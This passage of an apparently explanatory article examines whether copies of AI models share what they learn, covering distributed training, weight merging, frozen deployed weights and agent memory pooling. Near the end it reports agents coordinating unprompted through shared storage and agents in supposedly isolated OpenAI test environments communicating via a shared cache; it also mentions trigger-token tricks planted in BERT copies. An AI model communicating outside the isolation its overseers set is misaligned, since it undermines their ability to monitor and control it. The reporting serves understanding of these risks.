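However, not waiting can make the model perform worse. In a test with eight copies on chips of different speeds, the central program often used only one copy's update at a time. The average score on image tasks fell to 25.7, from 37.6 when the program waited for all eight. A short waiting period let more copies take part each time and brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. Similarly, Avraham and colleagues found that training models with a billion parameters went worse only when fewer than about 85% of the copies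 took part in the averaging.

Their own run, Pluralis-8B, differs most from training with complete copies of a model. They split the model into seven stages, and each contributor's computer held only one. Computers holding the same stage averaged a small fraction of their weights from time to time, in the background. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data center would have.

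### Why more copies help less and less

A gradient computed on a small batch is an estimate, and another batch would give a somewhat different one. Averaging gradients from more copies reduces the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of copies. Once the estimate is accurate enough to give a clear direction, more copies add little. The next gradient has to be computed after the model's weights are updated, so extra copies can't run successive steps in parallel.

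In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to estimate how large a batch is worth using. Their gradient noise scale compares how much the gradients of single examples vary with how large the average gradient is. In its simplest form, it is

noise scale = (variance of the single-example gradients) / (average gradient)²

With many parameters, the numerator is the sum of the variances for all of them, and the denominator is the squared length of the average gradient. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives a fuller version that puts more weight on directions in which the error curves more sharply.

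Suppose a model has one parameter, the average gradient is 2, and single-example gradients vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The noise scale is 20²/2² = 100 examples. The gradient from a single example points in the right direction only 54% of the time. The average over 100 examples has a standard deviation of 2, as large as the average gradient, and points in the right direction 84% of the time, while the average over 10,000 examples almost always does.

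In McCandlish's theory, a step with the best learning rate for its batch size makes 1 / (1 + noise scale / batch size) as much progress as a step with a perfect gradient. If each copy in the example processes 10 training examples per step, the returns are as follows:

| Copies | Examples per step | Share of the greatest possible progress | Speed compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 1× |
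| 10 | 100 | 50% | 5.5× |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% | 10× |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 10.9× |

Ten copies train 5.5 times as fast as one, but going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds only 9% to the speed. The critical batch size is the point where the returns start to diminish, and in this theory it equals the noise scale. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text.

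*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, measured the critical batch size directly in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. That size started small, grew quickly and then leveled off, in much the same way for both models. Training can therefore use more copies of a model later on than at the beginning. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss than the original run, with 43% fewer steps.

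*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that the simple noise scale can be orders of magnitude smaller than these direct measurements. The scale therefore helps explain why returns diminish, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate where they do. *OpenGNS* (2026) measured it again in several kinds of model and found that it depends mainly on the loss a model has reached and hardly at all on the model's size. Both results suggest that making a model bigger doesn't by itself create useful work for more copies.

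More text does. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that other researchers fitted to experiments in 2024:

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For a trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 10 million tokens per step, enough for a thousand copies to process 10,000 tokens each. Training on a hundred times as much text raises the critical size only about ninefold. The formula is an extrapolation at this scale, but it is consistent with Covenant-72B, whose 20 copies together processed 7.9 million tokens per step. The formula gives 10.5 million for that model's 1.1 trillion training tokens.

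DiLoCo raises the limit somewhat, because each copy takes its own steps on a smaller batch. Charles and colleagues' fitted trends suggest that the best total batch for a model with 10 billion parameters is about three times as large with two DiLoCo copies as with data-parallel training. But adding copies brings diminishing returns with DiLoCo too. When Douillard and colleagues increased the number of copies from one to eight, perplexity fell from 16.23 to 15.02. With 64 copies, which together read eight times as much text as the eight copies did, it fell only to 14.96.

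The limit also affects how well a model learns a single fact. If only one of a thousand copies trains on Ada's birthday, averaging divides the resulting change by a thousand. Below the critical batch size, engineers can largely make up for this by raising the learning rate in proportion to the number of copies. Well above it they can't, because such large steps would overshoot, so the birthday changes the shared weights less than it would change the weights of one copy training alone.

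### What this means for Hinton's claim

Developers already train large models using the averaging that Hinton describes. He credits it for how much chatbots can learn, but using copies mainly saves time. At the pace of Covenant-72B, a single copy would have needed about three and a half years to process 1.1 trillion tokens, while an average of 17 copies at a time could do it in under three months. Judging by Douillard and colleagues' experiment, the single copy would probably have learned at least as much from the same text. Pooling can therefore explain how a model gets through so much text, but not how it fits so much knowledge into each connection.

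He is less accurate when he says that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. In data-parallel training, all the copies make the same change at the same moment, so none of them learns anything before the others. That change is based on the average of all their gradients, and a fact that appeared in only one copy's data may need to appear many more times before any of them can recall it.

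Pooling requires the copies to have the same architecture, because averaging matches weights by position, combining the thousandth weight in one copy with the thousandth in every other. The copies need to start from the same weights, so that the weight at a given position has the same function in each copy. They must also combine often, because merging models after a long separation is harder. The exact method combines them at every step, and most of the DiLoCo experiments did so every 24 to 500 steps. A copy in Google's system that has been inactive for a long time rejoins by taking the current weights from another copy.

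## Can copies that have learned separately be merged afterwards?

Averaging works during training because the copies combine their weights often, so the weights never get far apart. Averaging the weights of two copies only after they have trained separately may produce a model with the skills of both, or a useless one.

### Why an average can be useless

A network's answers don't depend on the order of its hidden units, the ones between its input and its output. Suppose copy A has two hidden units, with incoming weights of 1 and −1. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and sends the result, or sends nothing if the result is negative. The network's output is the sum of what the units send. For an input of 5, the first unit sends 5 and the second sends nothing. For −5, the first sends nothing and the second sends 5. So the network removes any minus sign from its input.

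Copy B has the same two units in the opposite order, with weights of −1 and 1, and gives exactly the same answers. But averaging the two copies pairs 1 with −1 in both units, which gives each a weight of 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. Ten units have 3.6 million possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts roughly 10³⁵⁰⁰ for a small network with three layers of 512 units, compared with about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Two networks that start from different random weights have practically no chance of ending up with their units in the same order.

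Starting from the same random weights isn't enough either. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of each of several untrained image classifiers and trained both on the same pictures in different random orders. They tested 30 mixtures of the two sets of weights, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α running from 0 to 1. The error barrier is the highest error among these mixtures minus the average error of the two copies. If the barrier is close to zero, the copies have linear mode connectivity, and averaging their weights barely raises the error. For every network except the smallest, the error rose to the level of random guessing partway between the two copies.

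The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the beginning of their training. Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while, copied it, and let the copies finish training separately. The shared part had to be only 1.5% of training for one network and 20% for another. For two of the networks, giving the copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference. But both copies were learning the same task from the same pictures, which makes them much easier to merge than copies that have learned different things.

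### Putting the units back in order

If the units are only in a different order, a computer can reorder them before averaging. Swapping copy B's units in the example makes it identical to copy A, so averaging works perfectly. In real networks no two units match exactly, so Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the order that brings one copy's weights as close as possible to the other's. Their fastest method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves on to another layer, and repeats this until the match stops improving. It usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no training data.

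Reordering removed the barrier between two wide image classifiers that had started from different random weights. It failed with narrow versions of the same network. It lowered the barrier by 67% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The researchers also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, so the method relies on the kind of solution that ordinary training produces.

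In another experiment, two copies were trained on partly different pictures and then merged. One copy saw 20% of the pictures from 50 categories and 80% of those from another 50, and the other copy saw the reverse. The merged network had a lower loss on all 100 categories than either copy, but it wasn't more accurate, and a network trained on all the pictures did better.

*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) describes a further problem with merging more than two networks. The original method aligns each network with the average of the others, but an average of networks that aren't yet aligned may itself be useless, and so a poor target. The paper proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

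### Copies of one pretrained model

Most people who merge language models avoid the problem because their copies all come from one pretrained model. The copies split only after pretraining has settled roughly what each unit does, like those that Frankle and colleagues separated late enough. A shared origin makes merging likely to work but doesn't guarantee it, since Ainsworth and colleagues mention work that found exceptions even among fine-tuned copies.

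In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged many fine-tuned copies of an image model, and the average, which they called a model soup, matched or beat the best results on ImageNet at the time. For N copies with weights θ₁ to θ_N, the formula is

merged weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

If the copies have learned different tasks, dividing by N weakens what each one learned. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed task arithmetic, which starts from the pretrained weights θ₀ and adds up the changes that each copy made:

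merged weights = θ₀ + λ × [(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + … + (θ_N − θ₀)]

Setting λ to 1/N gives the plain average again. A larger λ preserves more of each change but moves the model further from its original weights. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models forgot less of the original model's general knowledge when λ was small.

Copies may also want to move the same weight in opposite directions. TIES merging deals with this in three steps. It first resets each copy's smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the same sign as the total:

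merged weight = θ₀ + λ × (average of the remaining changes with the winning sign)

Suppose four copies have changed a weight by +0.6, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.1.

| Method | Calculation | Merged change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 | +0.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1) | +0.4 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | Drop 0.1 as too small and −0.3 as outvoted, then (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 | +0.5 |

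Another common method, DARE, sets a random share p of each copy's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate.

### More copies and larger models

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of these methods, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* They fine-tuned versions of PaLM-2, an older Google model, on eight kinds of task, such as summarizing and answering questions, and merged two to eight of these specialists at a time. At 8 billion parameters, a merger of two specialists kept 66% of their separate performance on their own tasks, and a merger of eight kept only 39%. When the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, the figures were 91% and 86%. Larger models merged better, and at 64 billion parameters, all four methods gave similar results.

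On tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, a model merged from more than six large specialists did better than a single model trained on all their data. So merging can improve general ability while losing some of what each specialist learned.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extended this to 10,866 merged models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their specialists covered nine subjects in mathematics, science and programming. The average loss followed the formula

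loss = floor + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of specialists and b is small. Both the floor and A tend to be lower in larger models. If b is zero, going from one specialist to two lowers the loss by A/2, while going from eight to nine lowers it by only A/72. Five specialists typically gave at least 85% of the improvement that nine did, and six gave at least 90%.

The two studies measured different things, so this result is not necessarily more encouraging than the fall from 66% to 39%. Yadav and colleagues tested a merged model only on the tasks its specialists had learned. Wang and colleagues' average covers all nine subjects, including any that none of the merged specialists had studied, so it can improve with every added specialist even if performance on each specialist's own subject falls. In addition, five of the nine subjects were branches of mathematics, where specialists have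 a lot in common.

### What each specialist loses

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked the losses subject by subject in *FusionEval*. They trained five specialists, all from Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and merged them in many ways. The table shows scores in percent for the plain average and for DELLA, which combines ideas from TIES and DARE and did best overall among the methods that need no further training. The last column shows scores for a single model trained on 70% of each specialist's data.

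| Test | Specialist | Plain average | DELLA | One model trained on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 67.9 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 43.5 | 36.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 52.9 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 31.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 84.6 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Using software tools (BFCL v3) | 67.5 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 63.1 |

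DELLA did better than the specialists at mathematics, programming and science, and far better than joint training. But the joint model is a weak baseline. It scored 31.2 in science, compared with the specialist's 52.9, despite training on 70% of the specialist's data. The missing 30% seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Perhaps the data mixture or the training settings didn't suit the joint model.

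Tool use is the exception. The merged model scored 37.8, compared with 67.5 for the tool specialist and 28 to 30 for the four specialists that had never studied tools. It therefore kept only about a fifth of what the tool specialist had gained, even though its score was 56% of the specialist's. Distillation from the specialists brought the tool score back to 66.9, but took nearly 13 hours of training.

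Results also depend on the starting model. With Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, the best of six merging methods averaged 57% of the specialists' scores, and every method scored below the specialists on every test.

The order of merging also matters if specialists become available one at a time. With both plain averaging and DELLA, adding specialists to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 one by one gave average scores about 12% lower than merging all five at once. Adding the tool specialist last hardly improved tool use and made the model worse at mathematics, programming and following instructions.

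An earlier experiment suggests that skills survive merging when all the copies have learned them, but not when only one has. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained six copies of the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and taught each copy a different trick, such as labelling a review negative whenever it contained a made-up token. The average of all six copies classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate copies did, but retained almost nothing of any trick. A model trained on all six sets of data learned most of the tricks.

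Averaging can produce this pattern by itself. It shrinks a change that only one copy makes, as with Ada's birthday in the previous section, but a change that all six copies make keeps its full size. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the programming specialist scored 57.9 in competition mathematics without having studied it, so the two subjects have some useful changes in common. Only one specialist had learned to use tools, so averaging would shrink the changes specific to that skill.

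### How many new facts survive?

Usually only one copy has learned a given new fact. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to such facts when they taught separate sets to copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. They were looking for ways to update a 4-bit model without changing its released file, so they let each weight move only within the range that rounds to the same 4-bit value.

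The first test used invented facts that followed the same sentence patterns. One copy that learned the entire set recalled 56% of it. When two copies learned half each, each also recalled 56% of its own half, but averaging them produced a model that recalled only 25% of the whole set. Averaging four copies reduced recall to 14%. Two other merging methods, TIES and DARE, made little difference, giving 22% and 29% for two copies.

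They then used real facts, divided by subject. The two copies in the table learned medicine and everything else.

| Copies | How the researchers merged them | Own facts recalled before merging | All facts recalled after | Worst-hit copy's facts recalled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain average | 94% | 21% | 20% |
| 2 | TIES | 94% | 26% | 19% |
| 2 | Changes added at full strength | 94% | 62% | 51% |
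| 2 | Changes added, copies trained not to affect other text | 93% | 87% | 83% |
| 4 | Changes added, copies trained not to affect other text | 94% | 51% | 3% |
| 8 | Changes added, copies trained not to affect other text | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | Averaged in six rounds | 85% | 78% | 70% |
| 8 | Averaged in six rounds | 95% | 27% | 0% |

Plain averaging lost nearly four fifths of the facts. Adding the changes at full strength kept more of the facts but damaged the model, whose perplexity on a separate test of general text rose from about 29 to 95.

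Some copies lose far more than others in a merge, which the overall figures don't show. When Liu and colleagues added together the changes from four copies, the two that had learned from 432 and 508 sentences each kept 56% of their facts. The other two, which had learned from 156 and 68 sentences, kept 24% and 3%, though it is unclear which figure belongs to which copy. A copy that learned from few sentences can therefore lose nearly all its facts even when the merge keeps about half of the facts overall.

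*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested which facts survive merging. The researchers took 824 multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each one on the relevant Wikipedia page, which corrected 639 of the answers. They then repeatedly merged each successful adapter with random selections of the others and checked whether the answer was still right. Facts survived best if the original model had already given the right answer almost as high a probability as its wrong one. Some facts survived whichever adapters they were merged with. Merging seems to preserve small corrections better than knowledge that is new to the model.

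Giving more weight to adapters for tasks that the original model did badly helped those tasks, with little or no harm to the others.

### Interference

Merging can cause these losses even when no two copies change the same weights. Liu and colleagues gave each copy its own layers to change, but merging still cut recall of invented facts from 37% to 19% with two copies, and from 25% to 5% with four, which was no better than guessing.

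The copies interfered with one another's answers. Every input passes through all the layers, so a change that one copy makes to store its facts can also affect answers about another copy's facts. With four copies, each one's changes altered the model's predictions about the others' facts almost as much as its predictions about that copy's own facts. The invented facts had the same wording apart from the names, and the changes responded to that wording.

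This makes methods that resolve conflicts one weight at a time look less promising. Cai and colleagues similarly found that merged models with fewer sign conflicts weren't reliably better at using tools. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) tested four ways of merging five adapters that had each learned one document, and concluded that combining separately trained adapters causes the problem, whatever the method.

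Training can reduce interference before the merge. Liu and colleagues penalized each copy for changing the original model's predictions on unrelated text, and this produced the 87% in the table. The penalty worked there because medical text looks different from the other copy's text. It didn't help with the invented facts, because they all used the same sentence patterns and the copies couldn't distinguish their own questions from the others'.

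### Separation

The other remedy is to merge more often. Liu and colleagues did this with a form of federated averaging, the method from the previous section in which copies alternate between training alone and averaging. If a merge damages some of a copy's facts, the copy gets them wrong in its next round of training, and the training corrects them. With four copies and the same total training, dividing the training into three rounds preserved 40% of the real facts, while dividing it into six preserved 78%.

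Merging in several rounds is closer to the sharing that Hinton describes than a single merge at the end. More rounds don't always help, however. For two copies with invented facts, three rounds kept 33% and six kept 30%. Eight copies did badly even with six rounds, and one of them lost everything it had contributed.

### Answers that need both copies

A merged model may do badly on questions that need knowledge from both copies. *Merging Language and Domain Specific Models* (2025) describes merging a Japanese model with a medical one. The merged models did well on tests that needed knowledge in a single language. On medical questions in Japanese, they generally failed to beat the original models, and in most cases they did much worse than the Japanese model, which had no medical training.

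Linked facts cause a similar problem. Suppose one adapter has learned that Ada's doctor is Dr. Lee, and another that Dr. Lee works in Leeds. To say where Ada's doctor works, a model has to find the name and then use it to look up the city. *Position* (2025), a paper on reusing adapters, gives a mathematical argument that adding two such adapters doesn't provide this second step. The sum mixes the two adapters' answers, so the model may favor "Dr. Lee" or "Leeds" without using the name to look up the city.

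A single copy can sometimes connect facts it has learned. Liu and colleagues taught one copy pairs of linked facts in separate sentences, and it answered questions that required combining them about twice as often as the original model did with similar facts from its pretraining. Merging two copies may therefore preserve all their separate facts but leave the merged model unable to draw the conclusions that one well-taught copy could.

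### Conflicting lessons

Two copies may also need different values for the same weight. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, copies A and B settled at 3 and 4, but the best compromise was 3.8, because copy B's error rises four times as steeply as copy A's.

Fisher merging takes this into account. It multiplies each copy's weight by F, an estimate of how much that copy's predictions depend on it:

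merged weight = (F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂ + … + F_Nθ_N) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N)

With F equal to 1 for copy A and 4 for copy B, this gives (3 + 16) / 5 = 3.8, exactly the best value. The formula works less well for large networks because it treats each weight separately, while the best value of one weight depends on all the others. In Cai and colleagues' tests on the 4-billion-parameter model, Fisher merging kept more tool-use ability than the other methods that needed no training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it kept 68% of the specialists' scores on average, compared with 78% for plain averaging.

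No formula for combining weights can settle a conflict about facts. If one copy has learned that Ada's birthday is 10 December and another that it is 12 May, someone has to find out which is right.

### Capacity and routing

A merged model also has only as many weights as each copy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Do More Experts Fail?* that what merging can achieve has an upper limit, and that each added specialist model helps less as the usable space fills up.

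Merging copies that learned facts separately fails long before the weights are full, so lack of space doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues lost so many facts. Their four copies had learned from 1,164 sentences in total, which is about 116,000 bits even at 100 bits per sentence. A model with 1.7 billion parameters has room for over a billion bits at the 0.7 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

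A single adapter can run out of room, though. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on a phone book of invented names and numbers. One large adapter couldn't reliably hold all 64,000 tokens. Several small adapters with the same total number of parameters could, when each learned a different part and the researchers switched on the right one for each question.

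Switching between adapters in this way, called routing, avoids interference because the changes never mix, but something has to choose the adapter. Back and colleagues also gave each of 15 research papers its own adapter and chose between them by comparing the wording of the question with that of the papers. This did much worse than always choosing correctly, and could do worse than one adapter trained on all the papers. Several other ways of choosing didn't reliably close the gap.

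## Do copies in use today learn from one another?

The copies of a chatbot that serve the public run on the same fixed weights, and what one learns in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless someone arranges it. Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Telling the chatbot it did a good job doesn't change the weights. Anything it seems to remember from an earlier conversation comes from notes in a separate database.

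This was still the normal arrangement in late 2026. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, tests how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) build on their earlier work. It covers 17 combinations of model and software, some using recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The weights stay frozen in all 17, so anything an agent learns has to go into saved notes and instructions. Hinton's statement that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it therefore doesn't describe chatbots in daily use.

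### Waiting for the next version

Every copy of the next model can still learn from past conversations if the developer saves the records and trains the model on them. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Tesla's self-driving model, which can learn from the driving records of millions of people.

The delay is usually months. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months.

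Much of the information in conversations is lost when their records are used to train the next model. The model seldom stores a fact that it sees in only one conversation, but it is far more likely to learn a pattern that recurs in millions. The benefit of training on these records is also hard to measure, because a new version usually differs from the old one in many other ways.

### Updates every few hours

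Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has cut the delay to hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains it by reinforcement learning on whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

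0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it is worth showing one only if p is above 25%.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version are a poor guide to what the current one would do. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions for the next training step and releases another, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers who worked as much as before would have accepted about the same number of suggestions. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

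Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of use into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before release. Users can get a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

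This is quite close to the sharing Hinton describes, since all the copies receive one update based on everyone's experience. But the update captures very little of each experience, because an acceptance or rejection carries at most one bit of information, which makes the model more or less likely to repeat what it did. A programmer may explain her company's naming rules to one copy of Composer, but the version released five hours later almost certainly won't have learned them.

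### Notes for the next copy

Written notes can carry details like that, and another copy can use them as soon as it reads them. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training. The researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code library or database. Sixteen copies attempted each task at the same time, and only their first attempts counted towards the score. The researchers then passed the experience on to the copies that did the next task by putting records of successful attempts in their context, training a LoRA adapter, or doing both.

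| Tasks | Nothing passed on | Records in context | Trained adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a code library | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Managing files with apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Putting records in the context helped far more than training did, and doing both added only about two points over records alone. The adapter in the table was trained with reinforcement learning. Another method, which trained the model to imitate answers it had given with the help of hints, lowered the average to 27.1%.

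On the database tasks, the records also led copies to increasingly submit answers without first running a query to test them. Wrong submissions became more common, as did right ones. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking.

Full records take up a lot of context, so many systems condense them, but something useful can get lost. In Asawa, Glaze and colleagues' *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), agents did a series of related tasks, such as answering questions about an unfamiliar database. The researchers compared each agent's score with what it would have got by starting afresh every time:

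gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept its whole history in context and 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run.

Condensing can also be essential, though. In *EconSkills* (2026), agents looking up economic data on live websites succeeded 41.0% of the time without help and 49.3% with a "skill", a short set of reusable instructions drawn from a similar task. With a raw record of one such task, they succeeded only 7.0% of the time. Perhaps a single record leads an agent to copy steps that no longer fit, but the comparison tested only one format for skills and one for raw records.

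### Pooling between users

The coding-library and database experiments gave agents experience from their own kind of work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents gain from the experience of agents that work for other people. Its system, ShareMem, separates methods for doing a task from a particular user's preferences. For example, other users may benefit from a procedure for writing some piece of code but not from one programmer's naming rules. A language model rewrites each agent's experience to remove user-specific details, then adds it to a shared pool. When an agent starts a task, it gets up to five entries, the most relevant from its own memory and the pool combined.

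The scores in the table are for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and the last column gives the range for all four models tested.

| Test | No memory | Own user's memory | With sharing | Gain from sharing, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 2.4 to 4.1 points |
| Personal errands, such as deliveries | 7.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 1.3 to 2.5 points |
| Coding to a user's rules | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 0.2 to 2.9 points |

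Sharing helped every model on every test, but on errands and coding, knowing the user's own preferences helped many times more than sharing did. The website test also favors sharing, because the user's own memory never included the site being tested. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences too, the average score for errands and coding fell below ShareMem's for every model. One model's coding score dropped from 57.6 to 50.1, below its score with no sharing.

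Pooling experience may mostly pass on solutions that some agent has already found. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that skills compiled from an agent's successful attempts raised scores by 11.0 to 18.2 points on workplace tasks that the agent had solved. In another set of tests, the gain was only 0.6 points on tasks that the agent had never solved. *MemCo* (2026) notes that shared experience is also more useful in some environments than in others.

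Still, written skills have one advantage over averaged weights, because models that aren't copies can share them. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) describes moving skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different companies. The skills kept much of their benefit, though on average each model did better with skills drawn from its own attempts. *SkillClaw* (2026) proposes sharing skills continuously, by collecting sessions from many people's agents and using them to revise a common set.

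### Sharing that nobody planned

Agents can also pool what they know through storage they haven't been told is shared. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents were given short arithmetic tasks and a place to save intermediate results. The instructions never mentioned other agents, but two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another had to add up those of 659838 (39). Each then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, without knowing the other's number.

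When the agents shared a store, both got the product right in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. They never both got it right when each had a private store that looked exactly the same. Agents running one OpenAI model read one another's entries in all 50 runs when given a routine instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, they did so in only 1 of 50, because they looked at the store once, while it was still empty, and didn't look again.

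This has also happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared software cache.

### Exchanging internal states

Models could in principle exchange the numbers they compute while working, rather than text. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. The internal state behind it might be a list of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold up to 65,536 bits. Patel expects companies of AI workers to communicate this way, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

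He gives no measurements. In a footnote he raises a good objection, that having to put something into a few words forces a communicator to work out what matters. Sending internal states wouldn't make the learning permanent either. The receiving model would lose them along with the rest of its context, unless someone saved them or trained on them. Only a model with the same weights, or one that has learned to translate the states, could use them.

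### Why developers don't keep updating the weights

Patel's firms would need copies that keep learning. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases much of what a network had already learned. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989. It happens because new and old facts share the same weights. Ordinary training repairs the damage by repeating the old facts, which doesn't happen when a model learns only from today's conversations.

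Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught 1,000 trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one after another, using many paraphrases of each. They then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 71% with a LoRA adapter.

Their own method cut the loss to 11%. They replaced one layer of the model with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few, and for each new fact they changed just 500. To choose them, they scored every slot:

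score = share of the new text's lookups × log[(1,000 + 1) / (background batches using the slot + 1)]

The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. A slot that all 1,000 batches use probably does something general, such as grammar, and scores zero because log 1 = 0. A slot that only nine batches use has its share multiplied by 4.6, so it is much more likely to be chosen. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. But users might give a busy chatbot about a thousand facts in a few minutes, and the method works only on models built with memory slots.

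Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines weights that change quickly with others that change slowly. HOPE, the model built on it, beat standard transformers on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

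The older remedy is rehearsal, in which developers mix earlier examples into each new round of training. This works but takes more computation as the model accumulates experience. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation. It trains a new adapter every day on news, Wikipedia edits and online questions, and keeps a limited store of examples to rehearse. This method improved knowledge of new facts and retention of old ones by three to four points.

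Even a model that forgot nothing would need retesting after every update. Liu and colleagues, who ran the merging tests in the previous section, consider this a bigger burden than computing time. A company's benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi also warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Cursor does test Composer in every five-hour cycle, but a coding assistant has a narrower job than a general chatbot, so it can go wrong in fewer ways.

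*RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, therefore recommends putting new information in an external memory first. Developers would watch how the model uses that information, then train the weights only on what proves stable.

### Leaks and false lessons

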